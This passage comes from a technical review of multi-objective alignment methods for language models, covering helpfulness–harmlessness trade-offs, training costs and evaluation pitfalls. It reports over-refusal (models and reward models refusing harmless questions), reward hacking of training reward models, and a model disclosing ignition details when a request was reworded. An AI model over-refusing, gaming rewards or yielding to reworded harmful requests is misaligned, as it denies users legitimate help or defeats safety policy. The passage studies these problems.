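The $u$'s and $v$'s are trained vectors, so each product is a rank-one matrix. The first sum is the same for every weighting. The second gives each of the $m$ dimensions its own rank-one change, scaled by that dimension's weight $w_j$ and by a learned factor $s$. Zhong and colleagues need $s$ because the learned values $\sigma_i$ are typically between 0.00001 and 0.01, far smaller than the weights.

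Because the weights sum to one, $W(w)$ is exactly the weighted average of the matrices for the $m$ single-dimension settings. Panacea is therefore a form of parameter averaging that also trains the mixtures. But its specialists can differ only by rank-one changes in each matrix, while those of Rame and colleagues can differ much more.

Zhong and colleagues prove that their method recovers the entire Pareto front if the model can reach the best possible score for every weighting. This assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion, and the rank-one restriction makes it hard to satisfy, although they describe their assumptions as easy to satisfy.

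COS-DPO applies the same idea to preference pairs. Each training step draws a weighting and minimizes the weighted sum of the DPO losses for the dimensions. Small networks turn the weighting into a mask that rescales eight trainable vectors, which the method places before the prompt as if they were tokens.

With Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, Ren and colleagues measured a hypervolume of 0.169 for both COS-DPO and separate runs, and 0.143 for averaged DPO specialists. COS-DPO took about an eleventh of the training time of the separate runs. However, the hypervolume was calculated from errors in predicting preference labels, so it doesn't measure the quality of the generated text.

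COS-DPO also lets users adjust the KL penalty β after training. If $\pi_\beta$ is the trained policy and $\pi_0$ the starting model, the policy for a penalty $c$ times as large is proportional to $\pi_0^{\,1-1/c}\,\pi_\beta^{\,1/c}$. Doubling β thus means taking the geometric mean of the two models. Applying this formula during generation involves the same token-by-token approximation as MOD.

### Choosing which weightings to train on

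If one model could be optimal for every weighting, any training distribution that included all the weightings would have the same ideal solution. In practice, a model has limited capacity and training time, so it may perform worse on weightings that are rarely sampled during training.

Weightings are usually drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter per dimension and produces weights that sum to one. With two dimensions and both parameters equal to 1, every weighting is equally likely, and one of the two dimensions gets more than 90% of the weight in 20% of draws. This happens in about 0.2% of draws if both parameters are 5, and in 41% if both are 0.5.

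Lee and colleagues found that no fixed setting worked best everywhere. Of these three settings, 5 gave the best front for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humor and helpfulness. Lee and colleagues therefore change the distribution during training:

$$\max_\theta\;\min_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mathrm{Dir}(a)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,w)}\Big[\sum_j w_j\,r_j(x,y)\Big]$$

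Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters and $a$ the parameters of the distribution. The policy tries to raise the average score while an adversary chooses weightings on which the score is low. Their method, MAESTRO, puts the weighting in the prompt as an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", along with a description of each dimension. It then repeats three steps:

1. Draw eight weightings, generate a response for each and compute the weighted scores. The scores compare responses within the batch, so that a reward with large numbers doesn't dominate.
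2. Adjust $a$ to make low-scoring weightings more likely.
3. Draw 64 weightings from the new distribution and update the policy with PPO.

An adversary that always picked the worst weighting could jump abruptly between weightings. Limits on $a$ prevent this by keeping the draws somewhat spread out.

Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with five other methods, all using Llama-2-7B. One was to train a separate model for each weighting, which the table below leaves out. Another was Bone Soups, a version of parameter averaging that trains specialists on mixtures such as 70–30 instead of on single rewards. In the table, "front" is the hypervolume, and "request" is the average weighted reward when each model receives the weighting used to score it. Higher is better for both, and the figures are averages over five runs:

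| Method | Harmless–helpful: front / request | Humorous–helpful: front / request | Summary quality–faithfulness: front / request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 / 0.98 | 5.54 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.33 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 / 1.12 | 6.98 / 1.23 | 1.47 / 0.65 |
| RiC | 6.60 / 0.83 | 4.55 / 0.90 | 1.32 / 0.33 |
| Panacea | 7.72 / 0.77 | 4.46 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.67 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 / 1.32 | 8.87 / 1.51 | 1.48 / 0.60 |

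MAESTRO's lead on the two conversation tasks is several times the variation between runs. On summarization, its front is level with Bone Soups', and two methods have higher request scores. MAESTRO also had the highest minimum weighted reward across weightings on both conversation tasks. For harmlessness and helpfulness, its minimum was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for Bone Soups, the next best. On summarization, every method in the table except Panacea had a higher minimum than MAESTRO. MAESTRO's training took 9.0 GPU hours, about the same as an ordinary run for one weighting.

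It is less clear how much of this comes from the adversary. When Lee and colleagues replaced it with the three fixed distributions, the front for harmlessness and helpfulness was only modestly worse than MAESTRO's, though the difference was much larger for humor and helpfulness. So for the first pair, much of MAESTRO's lead over other methods probably comes from reinforcement learning with the weighting in the prompt.

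The adversary also doesn't distinguish weightings the model has learned poorly from weightings that score badly because the dimensions conflict. If the only possible answers score (1, 0) and (0, 1), a perfect policy earns 1 when all the weight is on one dimension but only 0.5 when the weights are equal. The adversary would still favor equal weights, where the policy has nothing left to learn. Targeting the gap between the policy's score and the best achievable score would avoid this, but measuring that gap would require a separate training run for each weighting.

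The baselines may not have been at their best either. MAESTRO matched or beat models trained separately for each weighting. A separate model could in principle learn whatever MAESTRO does for that weighting, so those models evidently fell short of their optimum. Lee and colleagues also had to reimplement Panacea, and they left out an optional step of Bone Soups because the released code tunes it on data that overlaps with the training set. However, they tested MAESTRO against Bone Soups at three learning rates, and MAESTRO had the better front each time.

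Lee and colleagues rescored the harmlessness and helpfulness results with reward models that none of the methods had used in training, to check whether the models had only learned to score well on particular reward models. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while RiC's front fell far behind. The test also showed that the original harmlessness reward model wrongly rewarded refusals to answer harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt.

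### Coverage, following requests and adding dimensions

A model can have a good front and still fail to follow the requested weighting. If it gave harmless answers when asked for helpful ones and helpful answers when asked for harmless ones, its hypervolume would be the same as if it had given each answer to the right request. On summarization, Panacea had the smallest front but the highest request score.

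By both measures, the newest results favor a single model with the weighting in its prompt over parameter averaging, at least when the dimensions conflict. But this depends on how developers train the model. RiC also puts its instructions in the prompt, but did worse than parameter averaging on both conversation tasks. Lee and colleagues didn't test MOD, and MOD's 12.8% gain over averaging comes from a different experiment, so how it would compare with MAESTRO is unknown.

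Prompt conditioning can produce real compromises. When MAESTRO was asked which animals one can hunt for fun, it gave a plain list with all the weight on helpfulness and refused with all the weight on harmlessness. With equal weights, it gave a list and advised checking local laws and getting a license.

Steering has little effect when the dimensions barely conflict. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses for every weighting, and even separate runs differed only slightly.

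Separate specialists make it easier to add a dimension, because developers can train one more specialist and leave the others unchanged, whether they average parameters or use MOD. Jang and colleagues report that their method stayed competitive when users wrote new preferences. But each added specialist reduces the others' shares of the mix.

A model that takes the weighting as input normally needs more training to learn a new dimension. Lee and colleagues suggest that changing the prompt may be enough. They trained MAESTRO on harmlessness and helpfulness, then prompted it to balance humor and helpfulness. They also ran the test with the two pairs swapped. The trained models covered four to five times the range of the starting model with the same prompts.

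That result is weaker than it looks because helpfulness appears in both pairs. The humor reward is also higher for short, casual replies, while the helpfulness description specifies thorough ones. When helpfulness has a low weight, a model could therefore score higher on humor by writing less, without learning anything about humor. A pair in which both dimensions are new would be a better test.

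## Where the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness comes from

Most methods so far take the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness as given and help developers choose a balance. Part of the trade-off is unavoidable, since no response can give someone a working bomb recipe and also be harmless. But other losses of helpfulness aren't needed for harmlessness, such as when a model refuses to describe in general terms how thieves steal cars, or gets worse at math after safety training. Different researchers have attributed these losses to the prompts, the training pairs, interference between updates, or the reward models.

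### Prompts with a single intent

Huang, Lin and colleagues, whose threshold rule for choosing DPO pairs appeared earlier, conclude that the conflict comes from the prompts, which limit how well any response can do on both dimensions. A Llama 3 model wrote 16, 32 or 64 responses to each of their safety and helpfulness prompts. A language model rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labeled it safe or unsafe. On the safety prompts, over 30% of responses got the lowest helpfulness score, and larger samples didn't improve the distribution of scores. Training on pairs chosen from larger samples didn't help either. When they trained on both datasets together, the helpfulness win rate was 53–54% at every sample size.

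The sampling results don't establish this. Drawing more responses from the same model only gives a better estimate of how often it produces each score. If the best response found stops improving, that only shows what this model tends to write. The judge is also told to reward detail and to ignore whether an answer is illegal or dangerous, so refusing a dangerous request has to score near the bottom. Under that definition of helpfulness, the limit is real for prompts to which any direct answer would be harmful, but it needn't hold for other prompts or definitions.

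Their method, MORA, adds a second request to the prompt:

1. Find safety prompts on which the model's average helpfulness score is below 3.5.
2. Have a language model merge each one with a random harmless request, in four versions.
3. Sample eight responses to each version, and discard versions whose responses are all safe or all unsafe.
4. Keep the version with the largest reward gap between its best safe response and its worst unsafe one, and train on those two responses with DPO.

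In one example, the user asks how to get a legally parked car towed, then asks which thinking errors cognitive behavioral therapy deals with. A good response answers the therapy question and declines to help with the car. MORA adds a question that the model can safely answer, so refusing everything is no longer the best safe response, but the conflict in the original request remains.

They replaced the safety prompts in their training data with 5,856 merged ones and trained for harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness in sequence. The baseline with the best average was OrthAlign, which confines the updates for different preferences to separate directions in the model's parameters. MORA's gains over it, in percentage points, were:

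| Model and helpfulness data | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, UltraFeedback | 12.4 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3, HelpSteer2 | 8.5 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 21.2 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 1.9 | 15.0 | 0.7 |

The paper's headline gains of 5 to 12.4% match the first row. For simultaneous training on two dimensions, it reports an average gain of 4.6 points over the best baseline. However, MORA's two scores in that setting, 96.5% and 79.1%, average 87.8, not the listed 86.7, which would make the gain 5.8 points.

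It is unclear how much of this comes from merging the prompts. Choosing pairs from the original prompts had already made nearly all responses harmless, so merging isn't needed for harmlessness. Merging may well preserve helpfulness, which fell below its starting level when Huang and colleagues trained on the unmerged prompts in two stages. But every merged prompt also contains an ordinary request, so the model gets more practice at being helpful. A run with the same number of ordinary requests added separately would show whether the merging itself matters.

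### Training that rewards only compliance or refusal

A refusal is often the easiest way to win a harmlessness comparison. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, notes that helpfulness labels favor detailed answers while harmlessness labels favor refusals. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), a policy trained with PPO on harmlessness alone refused most prompts and, of the methods compared, scored highest on harmlessness and lowest on helpfulness.

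*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's move away from refusal training, which teaches a model to answer requests classed as safe and refuse those classed as unsafe. Whether the model answers can depend heavily on how a request is worded. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic material when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when another prompt asked for the same information more bluntly.

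Safe-completion training applies the safety policy to the response instead of the request. The model first learns from examples to choose among a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward $r=h\cdot s$. The safety score $s$ is 1 for a response that follows the policy, 0 for a severe violation, and an intermediate value for a minor one. The helpfulness score $h$ is high if the response does what the user asked, or if it explains a refusal well and offers something useful instead.

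As in the earlier comparison of rules, this product can rank a safe partial answer above both an unsafe full answer and a bare refusal. Refusal training would never have rewarded the partial answer.

OpenAI compared the two approaches on a model similar to o4-mini, changing only the safety training. The test used about 9,000 safety-related ChatGPT prompts, with four responses to each. Safe-completion training made responses to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. On malicious prompts, the average helpfulness of safe responses rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1 on that scale and useful alternatives score 3, so much of the rise reflects what the training rewarded.

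Human reviewers provide a better check because they judged pairs of responses without seeing OpenAI's policy. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 beat o3 by similar margins, although those two models differ in much more than safety training.

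The gain therefore came from the same kinds of prompts that refusal training had used, which suggests that much of the conflict on ambiguous requests comes from the training method. OpenAI also loosened its policy to allow general information about wrongdoing, so it now accepts some responses that it once counted as unsafe. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work, in which other developers train models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

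### Updates that interfere

Even when a good response exists, training on one dimension can damage another. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested nine ways of combining objectives on nine models. In their main experiments, they trained models to solve math problems accurately, concisely and clearly. They counted a run as showing interference if one score fell well below its peak while another improved. With their own method included, interference occurred in 18 of 20 runs on two Qwen2.5 models but only 1 of 10 on Qwen3-1.7B.

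One Qwen2.5 model reached a final accuracy of 53.5% when trained on accuracy alone, but only 35.9% when trained on all three objectives. The lower accuracy therefore comes mostly from combining the objectives rather than from general training instability.

A short derivation shows one way this can happen. Let $s$ be the combined score, and suppose a small training step multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta s(y)}$ and renormalizes. To first order in $\eta$, the new probability is $\pi(y)\,(1+\eta\,(s(y)-\mathbb{E}[s]))$. Averaging reward $k$ over this distribution shows that it changes by

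$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[r_k]\;\approx\;\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_k,s)=\eta\sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_k,r_j)$$

A reward falls if its covariance with the combined score is negative. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and their correlation is −0.8. With equal weights, the covariance with the combined score is −0.3 for helpfulness and +1.2 for harmlessness, so helpfulness falls. If we first rescale both rewards to a standard deviation of 1, both covariances become +0.1 and both rewards rise. Normalizing each reward separately, as GDPO does, should therefore prevent this form of interference between two equally weighted rewards.

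Covariance doesn't explain every result. In the math runs, accuracy had a positive covariance on nearly every prompt, yet it fell from 50% to 36%. The formula describes one small step in which each response's probability can change freely, but in a real network these probabilities depend on shared parameters. Lu and Jiang suggest that, depending on the model, training can also stall near solutions that favor the easier objectives.

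COVER raises an objective's weight when that objective's covariance falls below a target. At the highest target tested, final accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, but the conciseness score fell from 0.96 to 0.86. Accuracy had 74% of the total weight by then, so part of this change just reflects a different trade-off between objectives.

Lu and Jiang also found interference even when the gradients for different objectives didn't strongly conflict, so correcting gradients may not be enough. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) corrects them and reports better trade-offs on summarization and safety than other methods that train directly on preferences. But helpfulness and harmlessness may not pull a model in opposite directions. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) found that training for each changed the parameters in moderately similar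 directions, and that the trade-off between the two objectives was small.

### Reward models that equate refusal with safety

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons or both, using Bai and colleagues' data. The models trained only on harmlessness comparisons chose correctly in 98.7% of test pairs where refusing was right, but in only 5.8% of pairs where the question was harmless and answering was right. Always preferring the refusal would have given 100% and 0%, so these models hardly distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones.

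The reward models trained on both kinds of comparison got right only 57% of the helpfulness judgments and 62% of the harmlessness judgments that at least one of the specialized models got right. These figures overstate the interference because they include lucky guesses. If two reward models chose at random, at least one would be right on 75% of two-way choices, and a third model choosing at random would be right on only half of those. Nearly half the neurons most active for each dimension were the same, which is better evidence of interference. When Tanwar and Atanasova copied the activity of these shared neurons into a mixed model, activity from a helpfulness model and activity from a harmlessness model pushed its judgments in opposite directions.

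A biased reward model can create a conflict that the task doesn't contain. Lee and colleagues used a GPT-2 harmlessness reward model trained on the harmlessness half of the same data, which probably explains why the model rewarded refusing a question about yogurt. A policy can raise its score from such a model by refusing harmless questions, and the resulting Pareto front then makes safety appear to require a loss of helpfulness. Better labels could reduce this problem. *RMB* made sure that its harmlessness labels didn't favor responses that sacrificed helpfulness.

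### Over-refusal and lost reasoning ability

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, usually because it resembles a dangerous one. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) measures it on 962 prompts from OR-Bench and 214 safe prompts from XSTest, two common tests, and counts both direct and indirect refusals. A safe completion that leaves out some details could count as an indirect refusal, so these tests may penalize the kind of response OpenAI now trains its models to give. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-level scale, from a direct answer to a refusal that shuts down the conversation, with partial answers and safe alternatives at level two.

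*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found the older tests close to saturated across six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. But over-refusal remains a problem, as Reflection AI's own test of Beam showed. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about biological research and argues that refusal rates rank the leading models wrongly. It adds 15 prompts that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time, because a model that answered everything would otherwise look perfect.

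Safety training can also reduce reasoning ability. *Safety Tax* (2025) fine-tuned reasoning models on safety data to restore the safety they had lost during reasoning training. Fine-tuning on a dataset of direct refusals lowered the accuracy of two models by 15.2 and 14.6 points. Another dataset, SafeChain, lowered accuracy less but also restored less safety.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the loss in reasoning ability to the source of the training text. Safety examples usually come from people or other models, and reasoning suffered more when the examples were less like what the model itself would write. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, rewriting the examples to match the model's own style improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% on one dataset and 21.2% on another while maintaining safety. Similarly, Ma and colleagues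 found that a stronger teacher from outside the student's model family made the student worse at math.

On this evidence, much of the loss comes from training on unfamiliar text rather than from learning to be safe. Reinforcement learning avoids such text because the model learns from its own responses. *SAVeR²* (2026) fine-tunes the model briefly, then uses reinforcement learning for safety training, with rewards that a program can verify. Some loss may remain with any method, since *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the remedies proposed by then still left a slight drop in general performance.

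### How papers measure the gains

Many papers evaluate policies with the same reward models used to train them, so a policy that exploits a flaw in the reward model gets a higher score for doing so. New prompts can expose such flaws. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) found that leading methods for preventing reward hacking failed when the prompts differed from the reward model's training data.

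MORA has a milder version of this problem, because Llama Guard both selected its training pairs and graded its harmlessness. The harmlessness test, AdvBench, consists of overtly harmful requests, and none of the paper's three benchmarks specifically measures over-refusal.

Language models acting as judges also tend to prefer longer answers. AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for length, but MORA's win rates come from a judge that simply scores each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10. Length could also affect the safe-completion results, since a refusal with a list of alternatives is much longer than a one-line apology. Human reviewers may be swayed by length as well. However, the same 2025 paper on reward modeling found that correcting for length alone did not prevent reward hacking.

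Hypervolume, the area that a set of policies dominates, has a different weakness, which is that it can include area from policies nobody would deploy. Suppose one method produces a single policy that scores 0.7 on both dimensions, and another produces three policies that score (1, 0.3), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 1). The second method has the larger hypervolume when measured from (0, 0), 0.55 compared with 0.49, although its only balanced policy is worse on both dimensions than the first method's policy. If nobody would deploy a policy that scores below 0.5 on either dimension, we should measure from (0.5, 0.5), which gives 0.04 for the first method and 0 for the second.

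Lee and colleagues measure from a point slightly below the worst score that any method received on each dimension, so adding one very poor baseline can give extreme policies more influence on the comparison. Some extreme policies are useless. In one of Lu and Jiang's runs, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Their faithfulness score rose because such short summaries have little room for errors, but their coverage of the source fell from 0.24 to 0.05.

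Several findings hold up under a different grader. The human reviews support safe-completion training, most clearly on helpfulness. MAESTRO kept its lead on harmlessness and helpfulness under reward models it hadn't trained on, though RiC did not. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) trained models to explain math in a more engaging way, and the gains in engagement remained when GPT-4o replaced a judge from the same model family as the training judge. The reasoning losses after safety training don't depend on a judge's preferences, because math problems have correct answers.

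The best independent evidence for MORA is its truthfulness score on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where it beat OrthAlign by 0.7 to 6.0 points. Its gains in harmlessness were larger, but they still need to be checked with a different safety classifier and with harmless requests that sound dangerous.

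## What each design costs

Extra references and preference dimensions can require more models in memory, more passes through those models, more training runs, more labels, and more models running when people use the result. The comparisons here use models with 7 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, or 14 GB per model. Fully training a model with the common Adam optimizer takes far more memory than running it, about 16 bytes per parameter or 112 GB, because training also stores a gradient, a more precise copy and two running averages for every parameter.

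### Storing reference probabilities in advance

DPO with three references requires each reference's log-probability for both responses in every pair. Keeping all three references in memory takes 42 GB. But neither the references nor the pairs change during training, so developers can run each reference over the data once, save the results and unload the model. For 60,000 pairs, about the size of UltraFeedback, that means saving 60,000 × 2 × 3 = 360,000 log-probabilities, or 1.4 MB at 4 bytes each.

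Le and colleagues point out that computing the references' values once and storing them lets small devices train against large references. Wu and Echarghaoui did this because they found that recomputing the values throughout training took too much compute. Their seven references have about 44 billion parameters in total and would take 88 GB, but training on 5,000 pairs needs only 70,000 stored values. Storing each reference's values separately also lets developers try new weightings of the references without running them again.

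Storing the reference model's log-probabilities is also common when there is only one reference. *Tulu 3* (2024) did this when training a 70-billion-parameter model with DPO, and also processed the preferred and rejected responses separately. In a test on eight H100 GPUs, the two changes lowered peak memory and barely changed the training loss.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that storing the reference model's probabilities, instead of keeping the model in memory, saves about 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model and doubles the available memory. The 140 GB is the model's size at 2 bytes per parameter, but whether available memory doubles depends on the type of training. In full training of a 7-billion-parameter policy, removing one reference saves 14 GB out of 126 GB, or 11%. The share is much larger with LoRA, but a reference that is the starting model doesn't need a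 separate copy there anyway, because developers can get its probabilities by switching off the small added matrices.

Dropping the reference model from DPO saves about a quarter of the computation. *ORPO* (2024) counts four forward passes per pair in DPO, two through the policy and two through the reference, so dropping the reference halves the number of forward passes. But the policy also needs a backward pass for each response, which takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. If a forward pass is one unit of work, the policy takes six units per pair and the reference takes two. Running three reference models during training brings the total to 12 units.

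Storing the values reduces this work only if training makes more than one pass through the data, because each reference has to process each response once either way. With three passes, storage removes two thirds of the work. Le and colleagues report that full fine-tuning on UltraFeedback took two to three days, but they don't give separate times for DPO and MRPO, so we can't tell how much time the extra references added.

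*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) notes that storing the reference model's values means keeping the same reference for the whole run. TR-DPO updates its reference, so it would have to recompute the values for the remaining pairs after every update. The report also notes that the model processes the shared prompt twice, once for each response, unless the code avoids this. With a 300-token prompt and two 200-token responses, processing the prompt only once would cut the work from 1,000 tokens to 700.

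Methods that compare whole next-token distributions need far more storage. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) stores the reference's score for every token in the vocabulary at every position, and describes this as worthwhile when the dataset is small and the model large. For 60,000 pairs of 200-token responses and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, one reference would need about 6 TB at 2 bytes per score. Storing only one value per response for the same reference takes 0.5 MB.

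### Why new responses remove the saving

In reinforcement learning and online DPO, the policy generates new responses throughout training, so every reference model has to score them during training instead of in advance. Keeping three references loaded again takes 42 GB of memory.

If a forward pass over one token counts as one unit of compute, generating a token takes one unit, training on it takes three, and each reference adds one. Going from one reference to three therefore raises the total from five units to seven, or 40%. Training time usually grows by less than that, because a reference can process all the tokens of a finished response at once, while the policy has to generate them one at a time.

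Storing three references at 4 bits per parameter reduces their memory to 10.5 GB. DeepSeek uses 4-bit values for the expert layers of its models, including teacher and reference models, and trains the models to tolerate the lost precision. Averaging the references' parameters into a single model instead reduces the memory to 14 GB, but SALSA's version requires a second fine-tuning run.

### Reward models and labels

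Reward models also take up memory during training, because each one has to score every new response. Two reward models and one reference model take 42 GB, as much as three reference models. Limiting harm instead of weighting it adds almost no memory, since λ is a single number. When the response pairs are fixed, developers can store reward scores in advance, as they do with reference probabilities, so MODPO doesn't need its reward models in memory during training.

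A single reward model with one output per dimension would take 14 GB instead of 28 GB, and tasks whose answers a program can check need no reward model. For other tasks, DeepSeek uses the policy as the judge and trains it to both judge and answer. This removes the separate reward model, but written judgments take time to generate. If a judgment is as long as the response, the policy writes twice as much text.

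Adding reference models requires no extra preference labels, so 60,000 pairs need 60,000 labels whether there is one reference or three. Labeling every pair on two dimensions takes 120,000 labels, and on five dimensions 300,000. Methods that train on a separate dataset for each dimension don't need every pair labeled on every dimension, but they still need enough data for each one.

### One run per weighting or one per dimension

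Lee and colleagues measured training time for harmlessness and helpfulness on an A100 GPU. A separate run for each of the eleven weightings they tested took 101.9 GPU hours in total. Training two specialist models and averaging their parameters took 18.5 hours, and Bone Soups took at least 18.8. Of the methods that train a single model for all weightings, RiC took 20.1 hours, Panacea 20.4 and MAESTRO 9.0. RiC and Panacea took longer partly because they used extra training stages or more passes through the data.

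An ordinary run took about 9.3 hours. At that rate, training a model for every weighting in steps of 10% would take about 610 hours for three dimensions (66 weightings) and 9,300 hours for five (1,001 weightings). Training one specialist per dimension would take about 28 hours for three dimensions and 46 for five. These estimates leave out the extra compute needed to run more reward models.

### Running the result

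A policy trained against several references needs no more computing resources to run than any other model of its size, because the references are used only in training. The same is true of a policy trained on one fixed weighting, but serving many weightings can require more.

Mixing specialists' predictions, as MOD does, requires running every specialist for every token. Two specialists take 28 GB, and each also needs its own record of the conversation in memory. A GPU has to read all the weights to generate a token for one user, which at 2 TB per second takes about 7 milliseconds for one model and 14 for two on the same GPU. Using separate GPUs avoids most of that delay but doubles the hardware.

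Parameter averaging produces a separate model for each weighting, so keeping 11 weightings ready takes 154 GB, unless the specialists differ only by small LoRA matrices. MOD can serve all 11 from the same 28 GB. A model that takes the weighting as part of its prompt needs only 14 GB and a few extra prompt tokens.

### Serving teachers

Much of the compute for distillation goes into training the teachers. Counting that training, Ma and colleagues used about 600,000 sequences for distillation, roughly 10–35% more than for mixed reinforcement learning.

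Ma and colleagues run each teacher as a separate service and send it each answer as soon as the student finishes it. The teacher scores that answer while the student writes others, so the teachers added almost no measurable time. The teachers still need their own hardware, and three 7-billion-parameter teachers take another 42 GB of GPU memory.

Keeping every teacher loaded is impractical at DeepSeek's scale. Ten teachers the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, would take 32 TB of memory at 2 bytes per parameter. DeepSeek keeps the teachers' weights in shared storage, loads them when needed and splits them across GPUs.

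How much data a teacher returns depends on the loss. Ma and colleagues use batches of 2,048 answers. If each answer has 10,000 tokens, one log-probability per token takes 82 MB. The teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position take about 8 GB, and scores for all 128,000 tokens in a vocabulary take 5.2 TB.

DeepSeek wanted the full distribution but found it impractical to store all the scores, even on disk. Most of a language model's network turns the text so far into a list of a few thousand numbers, called the hidden state, and a final layer, the prediction head, turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. DeepSeek stores only the hidden states and applies the teacher's prediction head when the student trains. With 4,096 numbers per position, the hidden states for the batch above take 168 GB, compared with 5.2 TB for the scores.

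The student's GPUs still need the teachers' prediction heads, each about 1 GB in this example. DeepSeek sorts the training samples by teacher, so it loads each head only once per small batch and keeps at most one in a GPU's memory at a time. It calls the extra computation negligible but gives no timings.

### Models with different tokenizers

Different model families usually have tokenizers that split text into tokens differently. This has little effect on the probability of a whole response, because each model's total over its tokens covers the same text. (Strictly, the total is the probability of one way of splitting the text, but this is usually close to the probability of the text itself.) DPO needs only these totals, so both Le and colleagues and Wu and Echarghaoui could combine references from different families. The totals can still differ widely between models, which probably caused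 some of the training failures described earlier.

Comparing models token by token is harder when their tokenizers differ. One model might split "harmless" into "harm" and "less", with log-probabilities of −3.0 and −0.5, while another treats it as a single token with a log-probability of −2.8. The second model's log-probability for the whole word is 0.7 higher, but that model has no separate value for "less" after "harm", so we can't say how much of the difference belongs to each token.

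One remedy is to compare the models only where both tokenizers end a token at the same character, and to give every token in between the same feedback. This works for the text the student wrote, but it doesn't provide the second model's full distribution after "harm", because that model never predicts a token at that point.

MOD, distillation and per-token KL penalties need models that share a vocabulary, or a way to align different vocabularies. Ma et al. and DeepSeek avoid the problem by training the teachers and student from the same model. In reinforcement learning with reference models from different families, developers can apply the KL penalty to the whole response, though this gives less precise feedback.

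Averages per token can also mislead when models tokenize text differently. If two models both give a response a log-probability of −200, but one splits it into 200 tokens and the other into 160, their averages are −1.00 and −1.25, even though they assign the text the same probability. If Wu and Echarghaoui divided by each reference model's own token count, their results could contain this distortion. Dividing by the number of characters would avoid it.

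### The designs side by side

The figures in the table are for 7-billion-parameter models, two preference dimensions and 11 weightings. Each design uses one reference, except for SimPO, distillation and the designs with three references. "Fixed models" are the references, reward models and teachers. The memory figures exclude the policy and the second network that PPO trains, and the number of training runs excludes those for reward models.

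| Design | Training runs | Fixed models in memory | Fixed-model passes per response | Dimensions labeled | Models run per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO, no reference | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO, one live reference | 1 | 14 GB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO, three live references | 1 | 42 GB | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO, three references with stored values | 1 | 0 | 3, before training | 1 | 1 |
| MODPO with stored values, one weighting | 1 | 0 | 2, before training | 2 | 1 |
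| Reinforcement learning, one reward model | 1 | 28 GB | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning, one reward model and three references | 1 | 56 GB | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning, weighted sum or limit, two reward models | 1 | 42 GB | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| One reinforcement learning run per weighting | 11 | 42 GB per run | 3 | 2 | 1 of 11 |
| Two specialists, averaged parameters | 2 | 28 GB per run | 2 | 2 | 1 |
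| Two specialists, mixed predictions (MOD) | 2 | 28 GB per run | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One model with the weighting in its prompt | 1 | 42 GB | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Distillation from three teachers | 3 for teachers, 1 for student | 42 GB | 1 | None beyond the teachers' training | 1 |
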